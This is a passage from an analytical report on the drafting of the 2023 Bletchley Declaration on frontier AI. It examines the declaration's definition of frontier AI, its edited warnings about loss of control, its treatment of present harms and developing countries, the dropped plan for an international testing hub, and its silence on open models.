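Clifford told the committee that the meaning of frontier AI had been "a contentious issue before we started the process", and called the declaration the first shared statement of what the term meant. He did not say who had disagreed or about what.

The term "frontier AI" was fairly new and closely associated with the companies it described. *From Turing to Tomorrow* records that "frontier AI regulation" became a common name for an approach aimed at the most powerful models. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft then founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, and the British government renamed its Foundation Model Taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce. Some academics continued to object to the term after the summit. *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* (2024) cites a March 2024 article in *AI and Ethics* titled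 "The harms of terminology: why we should reject so-called 'frontier AI'".

The definition expressly includes foundation models, which are general-purpose models that developers train on very broad data and others then adapt for particular uses. The "relevant" narrow systems could include a model built only to design biological molecules. Only the narrow systems need a harmful capability to qualify, but both kinds must match or exceed the capabilities of "today's most advanced models".

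This definition of frontier AI excludes many harmful systems. An ordinary program that unfairly rejects job applicants is not frontier AI, however many people it affects, because it is far less capable than today's best models. Computer Weekly's *AI Summit* left out this essential comparison with today's models, shortening the definition to any highly capable general-purpose model that can perform a wide variety of tasks. Under the shorter definition, a model would still count as frontier AI long after better ones had overtaken it.

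"Today's" can be read in two ways. If it means 1 November 2023, the standard is fixed at roughly the level of GPT-4, and more models will meet it each year until even fairly ordinary ones do. If it means whatever day the reader is considering, the standard rises as the best models improve, and older models no longer meet it. The second reading is more natural, because the governments also promise to sustain their understanding of the risks "as capabilities continue to increase".

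A moving standard suited the British argument, which was about what the next models might do. It keeps attention on the newest models, whose capabilities people understand least. But the definition can exclude an older model that is as dangerous as it was the year before, since the arrival of a better model does not make it less useful to an attacker. Some models will also always count as frontier AI, even if the most advanced ones turn out to be harmless.

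No participant has publicly explained why the definition has no numerical threshold, but setting one would have been technically difficult. As Clifford pointed out, investment does not reveal in advance what a particular model can do. A threshold based on spending or computing power would measure what went into a model, but governments were worried about what it could do. Any such figure would also soon have needed revision, given how fast he expected investment to grow.

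Governments use numerical thresholds in binding rules because companies need to know whether the rules apply to them. President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 set reporting requirements for models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵. The declaration imposed no duties that depended on a threshold, so its drafters could avoid choosing one.

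The definition may not have been new in the last two weeks of October. Britain had published almost the same wording in its September introduction to the summit, and the full draft may have contained it in a sentence that Bloomberg did not quote. If the draft did not contain it, the negotiators returned to Britain's September wording. The government's press release for the opening day announced "a shared understanding" of the opportunities and risks of frontier AI (UK Government, 2023). Its later statement to the UK Parliament used the more modest word "initial", which better suits a definition that does not specify what "relevant" and "highly capable" mean.

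### Did the edits weaken the warning?

Most of the edits to the fourth paragraph made the risk vaguer, which is the strongest evidence of dilution. The negotiators took out "dangerous" and the ranking of risks, added "may", and removed the phrase about increasing influence, which was the only description of how people might lose control. An official who reads the declaration alone cannot tell what an issue of control would look like, and a developer that has to explain its plans for preventing one could describe ordinary quality checks. If the phrase had remained, an official could have asked specifically whether the developer had tested for that behaviour.

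The draft was a proposal, and whoever wrote it may have asked for more than they expected to get, so this argument is wrong to treat it as a neutral starting point. The excerpts are also not a neutral sample of the draft, because journalists quote the most striking lines, and those usually look milder after negotiators edit them. Nobody outside the talks can see whether the negotiators strengthened some of the duller sentences.

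People who think the warning kept its substance can point out that the governments still accepted that AI models could cause catastrophic harm, whether or not anyone meant them to, which is the claim a sceptical government had most reason to resist. They also kept misuse and loss of control as the two sources of that harm. They described the capabilities as "hard to predict", which may be an addition and makes the paragraph more worrying. Countries that disagreed about how a catastrophe might happen could all accept the general wording, and a statement that both China and the United States endorse is more useful to later negotiators than a sharper one from a few allies. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) similarly called the trust built at the summit arguably as important as the commitments.

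Negotiators could use that defence for almost any edit, since they can always say that vaguer wording brought in one more country. It works here because "catastrophic" remained. The declaration is as strong as the draft on how bad the harm could be, but clearly weaker on how people could lose control of AI. Dropping the ranking also removed something Britain had wanted to say. Replacing "most dangerous" with "most significant" slightly weakened the warning, while "hard to predict", if it was new, strengthened it.

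### Who made the changes, and when

The wording probably changed within nine days of the draft, since the restricted Council of the EU paper in the Austrian Parliament's register, dated 25 October, already has "final version" in its title. Anyone can ask the Council to release the paper. It would show whether the wording changed again after 25 October, but probably not who asked for the earlier changes.

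No known source names the government behind any of these edits, and the main participants' published positions do not point to an obvious one. Milligan and Deutsch report that the European Commission wanted attention paid to the possibility that advanced systems could "lose control", so it had little reason to oppose the subject. When Clifford's team visited Beijing, researchers there brought up AI systems that copy and improve themselves. Gina Raimondo's warning that AI "may not operate as we intend" is close to the wording that replaced the power-seeking phrase, but she gave her speech after the text was final and may have taken the idea from it.

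The objection to "seek" may also have been scientific. The verb attributes a purpose to software, which many researchers consider misleading, so a delegation could have opposed it while taking the risk seriously. Britain may have made the change itself, since its own AI researchers were preparing material for the summit at the time.

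## How present harms and development entered the text

The declaration's first three paragraphs, more than a quarter of its text, are about the benefits of AI and the harms it already causes. Britain had planned a narrower scope, and its September introduction to the summit left bias, misinformation and mass automation mainly to other bodies. The governments at Bletchley nevertheless addressed bias and deceptive content before frontier AI in the declaration and called them "critically important", although their programme of work covered only frontier AI.

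### Recognition and a work programme

In the third paragraph, the governments "welcome" other bodies' work on present harms, "note" the potential for deceptive content, and "affirm the necessity and urgency" of dealing with all of these issues, but they assign no one a task. The declaration's firmest verb, "resolve", appears four times. Two of these promises specifically concern frontier AI, committing the governments to cooperate more closely on its risks and to support a research network. In another, they resolve to work on "the broad range of risks posed by AI", but through existing international forums. In the last, they promise to continue a global dialogue and do more research on frontier AI safety.

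The table compares how the final text, as the UK Government published it, treats present harms, development and frontier AI.

| | Present harms | Development | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmest wording on the subject | "Critically important" | Governments "welcome" policies that "could help" | Governments "resolve to intensify and sustain" cooperation |
| Where the work happens | Existing international fora and other initiatives | Not specified | The same fora and initiatives, including future AI Safety Summits |
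| Specific tasks | None | None | Shared evidence on risks, national policies, evaluation metrics, testing tools |
| New collaboration | None | None | A research network on frontier AI safety |

The Bletchley Declaration affirms the "urgency" of addressing present harms but describes understanding the risks of frontier AI as "especially urgent". This wording comes close to ranking the two groups of risks, though the governments did not rank them openly.

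Disinformation appears both among the present harms, as deceptive content, and among the frontier risks in the fourth paragraph, as a risk that frontier AI may "amplify". In the seventh paragraph, the participants ask developers to plan against "the amplification of other risks". A present harm can therefore come under the frontier programme if a frontier model makes it worse.

### Wording from New Delhi

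The third paragraph's list oddly mixes harms such as bias, qualities of a system such as transparency, and government actions such as regulation. This is probably because the drafters took the list from the G20 leaders' New Delhi declaration of 9 September 2023, which has the same items in the same order, from human rights to data protection, and differs by only a few words. The G20 leaders wrote that these things "must be addressed", which became "needs to be addressed" at Bletchley.

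Two other passages follow the G20 text closely. One is the fifth paragraph's wording on pro-innovation regulation that maximises benefits and takes risks into account. The other is the hope in the last paragraph that people can harness AI "responsibly for good and for all", a phrase that nearly matches the heading of the G20 leaders' passage on AI. Clifford mentioned a line on AI in the G20 communiqué when he spoke to Parliament, but did not connect it with the declaration.

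Fifteen of the 28 countries at Bletchley, including the United States, China, India, Brazil and Indonesia, belonged to the G20, as did the European Union. Diplomats like to reuse agreed language because a sherpa can hardly object to a sentence that their own leader has approved, in this case only seven weeks earlier. So it may be that nobody needed to fight for the present-harms list in October. Britain may have included it from the start as an easy way to meet demands for breadth, or another delegation may have asked for it and cited the New Delhi text.

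India chaired the G20 that year and led the work on the group's declaration. It therefore has a stronger claim than any other developing country at Bletchley to have shaped the wording, though only indirectly, and Britain had endorsed the same G20 text.

It is not known when the list entered the communiqué. The passages Milligan and Deutsch quote from the 16 October draft don't mention present harms, but they were reporting on catastrophic risk and had little reason to quote a familiar list.

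### More benefits than in the reported draft

Milligan and Deutsch report that the draft declaration highlighted AI's "transformative opportunities", particularly in health, education, science and clean energy. The final text keeps the phrase and all four examples, and adds food security, biodiversity, climate, the enjoyment of human rights and the Sustainable Development Goals.

The reporters may have shortened a longer list, but the grammar of the final version suggests that somebody added to it. The sentence refers to public services "such as health and education, food security, in science, clean energy", where the "in" before "science" makes little sense. Without "food security", the sentence reads more smoothly and gives Bloomberg's four examples in the same order. This evidence is weak, but it is consistent with the reporters' summary.

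No source links the additions to particular countries, such as food security to Kenya or Nigeria, or biodiversity to Brazil or Indonesia. Britain had its own reasons to include them, since one of its five objectives was to show how safe AI could do good around the world. On the second day, ministers discussed how AI could make food supply chains more efficient, according to the UK Government's summary of the roundtables.

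Another small edit, similar in tone, changed the draft's statement that AI must be safe "for the common good" to "for the good of all". The word "inclusive" appears six times in the declaration but in none of the published excerpts from the draft.

### The case for breadth

The best-known demand for a broader summit is an open letter to Sunak dated 30 October. Connected by Data, a British group that campaigns for public influence over data and AI, coordinated it with the Open Rights Group, which campaigns on digital rights, and the Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation of British unions. It had more than 100 signatories. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) lists Amnesty International, Mozilla and the American union federation AFL-CIO among them.

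They called the summit "a closed door event, overly focused on speculation about the remote 'existential risks'" of AI systems, and said the companies that built those systems were now trying to shape the rules. As examples of present harms, they cited workers fired by an algorithm, people unfairly profiled for a loan because of their identity or postcode, biometric surveillance, and predictive policing. They also wrote that a handful of large companies were squeezing out artists and small businesses.

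They objected partly to who was included. "Working people have yet to be given a seat at the table," said Kate Bell of the TUC in the announcement that Cantwell-Corn wrote. Abby Burke of the Open Rights Group added that British public bodies were already using automated decisions in ways that exposed citizens to error and bias. An international text about future models would not help those citizens.

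The declaration's third paragraph mentions bias, fairness, privacy and human rights. The declaration does not name surveillance or predictive policing, and it mentions employment only as an area where AI is already in use. It does not mention the market power of large AI companies.

The letter cannot have prompted the third paragraph, because EU governments had already been voting on the final text for three days when the letter appeared. But officials had heard similar concerns earlier. According to the UK government's summary of the 24 events connected with the summit, participants broadly accepted the focus on frontier risks but also raised deepfakes, disinformation, bias and job losses. At least two of the events took place before the date of the draft. The government warns that the summary does not represent a consensus, and the summary does not link any view to the communiqué.

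The signatories' most ambitious claim was that dealing with today's problems would "lay the foundations for managing future risks". This is plausible for institutions, since a regulator that learns to audit hiring software acquires staff, legal powers and habits of disclosure that it could use on stronger systems. The claim is much less plausible for technical knowledge, because studying loan decisions does not show whether a model can help someone design a pathogen.

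In an essay for the Blavatnik School of Government, Ciaran Martin argues that the dangers of AI are largely separate. He says that labour market disruption, disinformation and military AI need completely different responses, and concludes that there is no single thing called AI safety. If he is right, the signatories were too confident that work on one problem would carry over to others, and Britain was also wrong to hold a summit on "AI safety" as if it were one subject.

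Delegates inside the summit also disagreed about how broad the agenda should be, Cuéllar recalls. Some urged the others not to lose sight of bias, disinformation and disruption to jobs while they worked on more abstract catastrophic risks. Few denied that these issues mattered, he writes, but there was much debate about how to deal with them.

Marietje Schaake of Stanford University, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired the roundtable on AI's integration into society. The UK Government's summary of that session describes societal risks as "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality". Harris made a similar argument in London the same day. The participants wanted governments to clarify how existing rules on privacy, liability and intellectual property applied to AI, which would not need a new forum.

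According to the UK Government's chair's summary of the two days, participants wanted current harms tackled with "the same energy, cross-disciplinary expertise, and urgency" as frontier risks. The declaration contains no commitment to equal treatment. But the participants included companies, academics and campaigners as well as governments, and no delegation had to sign the summary.

### The case for focus

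The UK government's introduction to the summit defines AI safety as "the prevention and mitigation of harms from AI", including psychological and economic harm to individuals. That definition is broad enough to cover nearly everything in the open letter.

The government still confined the summit to misuse and loss of control, because other organisations were already working on other AI issues. It named the OECD, the Council of Europe, the G7's Hiroshima process, and the Global Partnership on AI, a group of governments that supports research and practical projects. The Council of Europe was negotiating a treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. A two-day meeting with a non-binding communiqué could add little to that work, but it could achieve more on frontier safety, where no other body had brought governments and companies together.

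Britain had also planned a summit of only around 100 people. Computer Weekly reports that Sunak admitted the existential danger was "not a risk that people need to be losing sleep over right now". But he thought the consequences would be so serious if it materialised that the summit should prioritise a first international statement on the nature of these risks.

Dividing the work this way depends on the other bodies doing their share and on the affected countries being represented in them. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda belonged to none of the four bodies that Britain named, and the introduction did not mention the United Nations, where they had a seat. Leaving bias and automation to "existing international processes" could therefore mean leaving them to bodies that excluded these countries. The declaration's phrase "existing international fora" is broader because it also covers the UN.

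UN Secretary-General António Guterres argued for the wider approach at the summit. *At UK’s AI Summit, Guterres says risks outweigh rewards without global oversight* (UN News, 2023) reports that he wanted oversight based on the UN Charter and full respect for human rights.

### Clifford on whether bias is a safety risk

A week after the summit, Greg Clark, chair of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked Clifford whether unacceptable bias in an AI was a safety risk. "I think it is a safety risk," Clifford replied, according to the committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023). He said the same of electoral interference and misinformation. He added that many of these risks were "exacerbated, rather than created, by AI", but that a large enough increase could turn an old problem into a different one.

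When Clark asked where agreement had been hardest to reach, Clifford declined to discuss the content of the negotiations but named three unresolved questions. One was how far bias, discrimination and unequal economic impact should count as safety issues, and he expected "fierce international debate" about it. He called it "completely legitimate" to say that AI's benefits and harms went far beyond catastrophe. He also rejected the division between long-term and short-term risks, because the next models were only months away.

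Clifford described the position of poorer countries as a question of "AI takers and AI makers". The very few companies that could afford to train the largest models were in the United States, London or China. He asked where the global south fitted in, and whether it was right for so few companies to dominate the market if the models were as powerful as their makers claimed. He said this "came up a lot at the safety summit".

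His answer is good evidence that breadth was actively disputed, but weaker evidence about the drafting, because open-source models were the only issue he said had come up in the communiqué. His own view was also broader than the text he had helped negotiate, since he treated bias as part of safety, whereas the declaration lists them separately among the present harms.

Clifford told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that reports of Britain excluding the subject were wrong. British researchers had demonstrated a model that gave less ambitious advice when the user seemed to be working class. He thought it was "semantics" whether to call that a safety question. That is a reasonable view for a company fixing the model, but the distinction matters in the declaration because the governments attached their work programme to only one of the two categories of risk.

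Emran Mian, who gave evidence beside him, said the split between campaigners on present harms and companies worried about existential risk was "massively oversold". The civil society groups on the guest list were not all in one camp, and companies worked on bias too. He addressed the range of opinion at Bletchley, but not the TUC's complaint that workers lacked proper representation.

### What developing countries asked for

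Of the six developing countries whose positions are easiest to trace, only India and Nigeria are known to have made substantial public statements at the summit. Rwanda's technology minister, Paula Ingabire, attended, but the positions of Rwanda, Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya can be inferred only from later speeches and domestic policy.

India's technology minister, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, called for accountability in the opening plenary, according to ThePrint's *India looks at AI with prism of openness, safety, trust and accountability* (2023). He said governments had let innovation get ahead of regulation for 10 or 15 years, and that social media had brought toxicity and misinformation as a result. He wanted platforms to answer for harm to their users, whether AI or the wider internet had caused it. He said he did not understand the phrase "AI for good", since technology should always be for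 the good. He also said a coalition of nations should shape the future of technology, "rather than one country or two countries".

On the second day he again demanded safety and trust for users and accountability for platforms, according to IndiaAI (2023), a government website. He did not ask for aid, and his concerns were closer to the paragraph on present harms than to the clause on developing countries.

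Nigeria's minister for the digital economy, Bosun Tijani, spoke more about development. Condia's *Nigeria, Kenya and Rwanda to ensure AI safety with ‘The Bletchley Declaration’* quotes him as saying that AI offered a historic opportunity to spread knowledge, provided it was developed safely, ethically and inclusively. Arise News' *28 countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* reports his statement that policymakers had to ensure Nigeria could take part in creating value from AI. He wanted to work with "long-standing allies to deepen our capacity and knowledge".

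Domestically, Kenya was dealing with a present harm, while Rwanda was pursuing a development plan. Kenya had recently stopped Worldcoin, a cryptocurrency project that scanned people's eyes, from recruiting new users while it investigated privacy and security. Condia reports that Rwanda had adopted a national AI policy in April 2023 and set aside about $76.5 million for it over five years. Neither example shows what the country's delegation said about the draft.

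In January 2025 Ingabire spoke of the need to "democratize access to compute capacity" and to models, according to allAfrica. Asked later about the summits since Bletchley, she said a global compact on AI was possible but would have to reflect different cultures and languages (Digital Watch's *Building Trusted AI at Scale Cities Startups & Digital Sovereignty*). In Paris in February 2025, Brazil's foreign minister, Mauro Vieira, said he wanted the UN involved and developing countries adequately represented, O Mundo Diplomático reports. He warned that AI in the hands of a few could damage democracy. These views may well go back to 2023, but no public record shows it.

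The sixth paragraph of the declaration covers the digital divide and capacity building in very cautious terms. The governments welcome policies that "could help" developing countries, say that international collaboration "should endeavour" to involve a broad range of partners "as appropriate", and promise no funding.

Nigeria's wish to deepen its capacity most closely matches the clause. But Tijani's words appeared after the text was final, and any British official writing for a mixed audience would have thought of capacity building. China was also calling for a greater voice for developing countries. The reference to the Sustainable Development Goals is even harder to trace, since every UN member had adopted them in 2015 and the G20 leaders had linked them to AI in September.

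Cuéllar remembers delegates raising technology transfer, but the declaration does not mention it. According to the chair's summary by the UK Government, participants also pointed out that developing countries may lack the technology to build AI and still feel its effects. The declaration promises them no access to computing power or models. Such access would have been a real concession by the countries and companies that had them, whereas countries could endorse capacity building without committing any money.

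### Did the broad wording change anything?

The declaration's broad scope plausibly helped secure agreement, but this is an inference, because no government has said it would have refused a text confined to frontier AI. Rwanda and Chile had no frontier developers to regulate, and a text that also mentioned their own concerns gave them more reason to endorse it.

At the summit, Britain announced an £80 million collaboration with Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and others to support AI expertise and computing power, beginning in Africa. Britain's share was £38 million, according to the UK government's *UK unites with global partners to accelerate development using AI* (2023). The collaboration is the sort of policy that the declaration's sixth paragraph welcomes, but the declaration does not mention it. The partners must have arranged it before the text came out, so it did not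 result from that paragraph. By comparison, Mian said Britain had committed £100 million to its AI Safety Institute for that financial year and the next.

Britain said in October 2023 that its AI Safety Institute would examine social harms such as bias and disinformation as well as extreme risks. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and said that it would not focus on bias, even though Britain had hosted the summit and endorsed the declaration's third paragraph.

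Ministers had backed a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI, but the interim version of May 2024 also covered bias, disruption to jobs and a "global AI divide". The experts whom governments had nominated may have wanted to include those subjects anyway, so the declaration deserves at most part of the credit.

Outside readers were not much impressed by the declaration's breadth. After the summit, Connected by Data wrote in its *Data Policy Digest* that the declaration recognised existing uses and harms "before focusing on the frontier", and did not claim the third paragraph as a success for the open letter. Six months later, Chatham House's *The Seoul AI summit should put local capacity at the heart of AI for international development* (2024) still described the conversation as having "a narrow but important focus on safety", although it gave Britain credit for the development programme.

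The *Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence*, which African governments adopted in Kigali on 4 April 2025, refers in its preamble to the "foundational outcomes" of the summits at Bletchley, Seoul and Paris (AI Expo Africa, 2025). This reference does not single out the Bletchley Declaration's development clause.

The later summits moved towards economic opportunity and the use of AI, a change the Carnegie Endowment discussed with Cuéllar, who attended all four summits from Bletchley to Delhi. People who wanted a broader agenda in 2023 could see this as progress, while those who agreed with Britain could see it as the loss of the one forum that had been doing something different. The Bletchley wording gave later hosts language to build on, but they had their own reasons to talk about opportunity and would probably have done so without it.

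## Why the text created no institution or rule and is silent on open models

The Bletchley Declaration does not create a new body or require any country to pass a law. It also does not mention open models, which anyone can download in full and run or alter without the developer's help. Some British officials had wanted an international body to test AI, while the British government was reluctant to legislate. Clifford has acknowledged that open models came up during the drafting.

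### The plan for a testing hub

In September 2023, some British officials wanted the Frontier AI Taskforce, which was learning to test advanced models, to serve other countries as well. Few governments had staff who could test a frontier model, and a shared hub would have given developers one set of testers to deal with.

The plan became public in New York on 22 September, when Dowden (2023) said in *Deputy Prime Minister Oliver Dowden’s speech to the UN General Assembly* that he wanted the taskforce to become "a permanent institutional structure, with an international offer". He did not explain what Britain would offer. The Independent took him to mean that the taskforce could develop expertise for use abroad, a much smaller role than testing models for other governments. Dowden added that building this capacity in "liberal, democratic countries" was important. A hub on those terms would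 have excluded China, whose invitation Britain had publicly confirmed three days earlier.

Clifford played the idea down on 3 October, writing on X that the summit was not about setting up a single new international institution and that most countries would want to evaluate frontier models themselves. But people familiar with the government's plans told journalists that Sunak would present a roadmap for an AI Safety Institute to like-minded countries and companies on the summit's second day. The institute would grow out of the taskforce and help governments assess risks to national security. A draft agenda also mentioned the institute.

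These reports place the proposal in the restricted session. The published excerpts from the 16 October draft do not mention a hub, so the proposal may never have been in the communiqué. Shortly before the summit, Clifford wrote in *Britain can become a leader in AI safety* that "we need to build international public sector capacity", which could mean one shared institute or many national ones.

Britain ended up with a national institute. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, published on 2 November, still calls it a "global hub", but it had only two foreign partnerships, with the American institute and Singapore's government. Japan and Canada welcomed the institute. Germany said it was "interestedly taking notice" and looked forward to exploring cooperation. None of these governments said that Britain would test models on its behalf.

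### The American institute

Raimondo announced at the summit on 1 November that the United States would create its own AI Safety Institute. It would be part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for technical standards. She promised a formal partnership with the British institute, and the US Department of Commerce (2023) said the American institute would also work with similar bodies in "ally and partner nations". The American plan therefore involved several national institutes.

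Bloomberg's *Rishi Sunak Finds US Reluctant to Give Ground on AI Safety* (2023) presents the announcement as a sign that the United States did not want to give up leadership. Anand Menon, director of the think tank UK in a Changing Europe, told Bloomberg the timing was "insensitive". A British official replied that the United States had told Britain about its institute months earlier and had planned to announce it at the summit. Mian later told the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the Americans had confirmed it "shortly before the summit". The two accounts are compatible if Britain learned of the plan months ahead but received confirmation only shortly before the summit.

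If the official was right, Britain probably knew of the American plan when Clifford wrote his post, and perhaps when Dowden spoke in New York. That would explain why Clifford expected countries to build their own capacity. But the official was responding to the suggestion that Washington had upstaged Sunak, which was a reason to make the announcement sound coordinated.

A hub without the United States would have made little sense, because most of the leading developers were American. Even with the United States, it would have faced practical obstacles. Clifford told the committee that the taskforce's access agreements with three companies were "hugely complex" because they involved commercial secrets, intellectual property and security. The testers also needed the companies to promise not to use test inputs in future models, since a question about a weapon can itself be sensitive. Companies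 and intelligence agencies would probably have been even more cautious with a body that answered to many governments.

Outsiders did not immediately see that the idea had failed. After the summit, the Lowy Institute still thought Sunak planned to work with the United States to develop a testing institute in Britain.

### A network, existing fora and more summits

The declaration supports an "internationally inclusive" network for research on the safety of frontier AI. The network is to take in and add to current and future cooperation, whether between two countries, within a small group or among many. Both the partnership between the British and American institutes and a United Nations panel could therefore count as part of it. The governments gave the network no secretariat, budget or list of members.

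ITPro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides* reports that Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who chaired a roundtable on the first day, said every country should have something like an AI safety institute and the institutes should work together in a network. ITPro took it as a bad sign that he was still lobbying for cooperation after governments had agreed the declaration. That is a little harsh, because his proposal went further than the declaration, but his lobbying does show how little the governments had settled.

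For everything else the governments relied mainly on existing bodies. The declaration mentions "existing international fora" four times and "existing fora" once, each time followed by "other relevant initiatives". Mentioning existing fora reassured governments that did not want a rival to the UN, the OECD or the G7. The added phrase allowed for almost anything else, including Britain's own series of summits.

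The drafters avoided ranking international bodies by naming none of them. The chair's summary by the UK Government mentions several candidate bodies and initiatives, including the G20, UNESCO, South Korea's New Digital Order proposal, China's Global AI Governance Initiative and the African Union's work on a continental strategy. A government could take the declaration as support for whichever of these it preferred.

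The declaration was more conservative than Dowden's speech in September, in which he said that AI required "a new form of multilateralism" and that governments might not yet know which forums to use to deal with its risks. Some participants at Bletchley wanted a new institution. CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2* reports that Lee Jong-ho, South Korea's science minister, called on the first day for an international AI organisation under the UN. Britain worried that UN processes were too slow, and the declaration neither supports nor rules out such an organisation.

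Britain's plan for a "State of the Science" report, which accompanied the draft, came closest to creating a standing body, but its panel would summarise research without making recommendations. Future summits were the other new element. They are quick to arrange and need no treaty, but they have no permanent staff and happen only if a country offers to host.

National institutes later did part of what the hub's supporters had wanted. *Remarks by U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo* calls the 2024 memorandum between the United States and Britain the "culmination" of the promise Raimondo made at Bletchley. In May 2024 she announced a plan for a global network of safety institutes, according to NIST's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*. Opinio Juris' *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) says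 the British institute is the only well-resourced one and leads or co-leads many of the network's activities. Britain thus gained some of the influence a hub might have given it, but by spending more than others on its own institute.

### Whether it was too early to legislate

A week before the summit, Sunak said that countries "shouldn't be in a rush to regulate" AI. At his closing press conference, he argued that governments first had to be able to find out what the models could do. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* also puts a better understanding of advanced systems first, which "will then inform our regulatory framework".

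Jonathan Berry, the British minister for AI, said the government planned no AI legislation for the coming session of Parliament, although the Commons committee had recommended a narrow bill. When Tracey Crouch, a Conservative member, asked why there was no bill, Mian answered that the government had seen no evidence that existing regulators lacked the powers they needed. Regulators of data protection, medicines and competition would apply existing laws.

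Dowden sounded much less patient than Sunak. He had told the UN that governments used to regulate new technologies after the event, but that for AI they had to develop rules "in a parallel process with the technological progress". He also complained that global regulation was falling behind. His remarks do not contradict Sunak's, since learning to test models could be the start of a parallel process.

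Other governments were already making rules. The European Union was finishing its AI Act, and Biden had just signed his executive order on AI. China had binding rules on recommendation algorithms and synthetic media, and since 15 August 2023 also on generative AI services for the public. By signing a statement that it was too early to legislate, the EU and China would have criticised their own policies, as Britain would have by signing a call for new laws.

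Clifford told the committee that people should distinguish the broad regulation of AI from AI safety, on which he saw "tight alignment" between Britain and the EU. His claim is convincing for the description of the risks but less so for the remedies, because he also pointed out that the EU had yet to decide whether and how to regulate the most powerful general-purpose models.

Some participants wanted stricter rules than any of these governments had adopted. The chair's summary by the UK Government records a suggestion that governments might, in certain circumstances, presume a model dangerous until its developer proved it safe. The model would then have to pass through "gates" before release. The summary also records a suggestion that governments should test models early in training. The participants left both suggestions for future summits.

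### What the qualifying phrases permit

The word "appropriate" occurs nine times in the declaration. The table counts the main qualifiers in the text that the UK Government published.

| Phrase | Times | What it qualifies | What it permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Pro-innovation and proportionate" | 1 | The approach to regulation that countries should consider | Light or heavy regulation, if the government regards it as proportionate |
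| "National circumstances and applicable legal frameworks" | 2 | How countries classify risks; how their policies on frontier AI may differ | Keeping existing law, or having no law on AI |
| "As appropriate" | 3 | Acting on frontier risks; involving partners; collaborating on policies | Deciding that no action is needed, or choosing whom to work with |
| "Where appropriate" | 2 | Classifying risks; cooperating on principles and codes | Doing without risk categories, or staying out of a code |

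The British government used "pro-innovation" in the title of its March 2023 white paper. The EU could accept the phrase because proportionality is a general principle of its law, and because the Commission presented the AI Act as aimed only at high risks. China also says its rules on generative AI encourage innovation. Britain, the EU and China have very different systems, but each could say that its own met the description.

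The phrase about national circumstances has a greater effect because it makes a country's own law the standard for judging its policy. It protects both the EU's risk categories and China's rules on what a chatbot may say, and a country without any AI law can rely on it too. The UK Government repeats the phrase in the chair's summary, where many participants affirm that compatible approaches do not require "complete uniformity".

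The governments resolve to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on frontier risks. Because "as appropriate" applies only to "act", they promise to identify and understand the risks, but each government decides for itself whether to act on them. This matches the British view that understanding should come first. The EU could still complete its AI Act without contradicting the wording.

These qualifiers do not seem to result from China's presence, since close allies wanted the same freedom from one another. The UK government's record of the testing agreement, in which China took no part, refers to "locally applicable legal frameworks" and uses "as appropriate" and "where possible".

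### Open models

Clifford told the committee that open-source models "came up in the communiqué and the roundtables". He expected them to be among the "thorniest issues" for policymakers. The declaration does not mention them, and neither do the passages that Milligan and Deutsch quote from the draft. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the negotiators deleted a sentence about them or could not agree to add one.

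Most people use an AI model through the developer's website or app, so the developer can refuse requests, look for abuse and withdraw the model. When a company releases an open model, it publishes the weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, so users can run their own copies. They can also fine-tune the model by training it further on their own data. Clifford said most fine-tuning was benign and commercially valuable, but some could be malign. For example, a user can train a model to stop refusing dangerous requests.

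Supporters of open models want people to be able to see how powerful systems work and adapt them without depending on a few American companies. France had a commercial interest in this argument because a French company, Mistral, had released its first model for free download in September. Clifford said Britain invited Mistral to the second day because its focus on open source made it "an important voice to have at the table".

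Countries without a frontier developer had a similar interest. A university or ministry can adapt an open model to a local language and keep its data in the country, although it still needs the computers to run the model. In his opening speech, Wu asked for a stronger voice for developing countries together with AI on open-source terms. No public record shows that France or any developing country pressed for a sentence on open models in the communiqué, so the claim that they did is an inference from their interests.

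Britain and the United States worried more about misuse. Clifford summarised the case against open models as "irreversible proliferation", because nobody can recall the copies once a model is public. Raimondo said every country had to help keep dangerous AI from falling "into the wrong hands". The British government announced that its institute would test powerful new models before their launch, "including open-source models". Clifford said testers would need the full model for an open release, because an attacker would have it too. But neither government proposed a ban, and Biden's order asked officials to consult on the risks and benefits of models with widely available weights.

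People from the same country also disagreed. Meta, an American company, was one of the most prominent supporters of open release. Wu praised open-source terms, while Yi Zeng, also from China, reported his roundtable's concern that open-sourcing large models could be a major risk. Cuéllar recalls that most people in the AI safety community saw serious risks in completely open models and that "a few puritans" defended them. The word "puritans" suggests that he sympathized with the majority, though he accepted that open models might keep economic power from concentrating in a few companies.

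Even a balanced sentence about open models in the declaration might have caused trouble, because people negotiating the AI Act in Brussels could have quoted it against one another. The UK Government put such a sentence in the chair's summary, which it could publish without anyone else's consent. It wrote that open-source models might pose particular risks but might also promote innovation and transparency, including in safety techniques.

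The declaration covers open models even though it does not mention them, because a sufficiently capable model counts as frontier AI whether or not its weights are public. The governments also ask developers to explain how they plan to "measure, monitor and mitigate" harmful capabilities. A company can monitor how a model is used on its own servers, but it cannot monitor every copy once it has published the weights. A government that distrusts open models could therefore cite this passage against them. Their supporters could answer that the governments ask only for "context-appropriate" transparency and accountability.

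### Would a stricter text have lost signatories?

Martha Bennett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told ITPro that the declaration would not have "any real impact on how AI is regulated". She found more substance in the EU's AI Act, Biden's order and the G7's code of conduct. PoliticsHome reported that the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, called for legislation to follow the summit's agreements.

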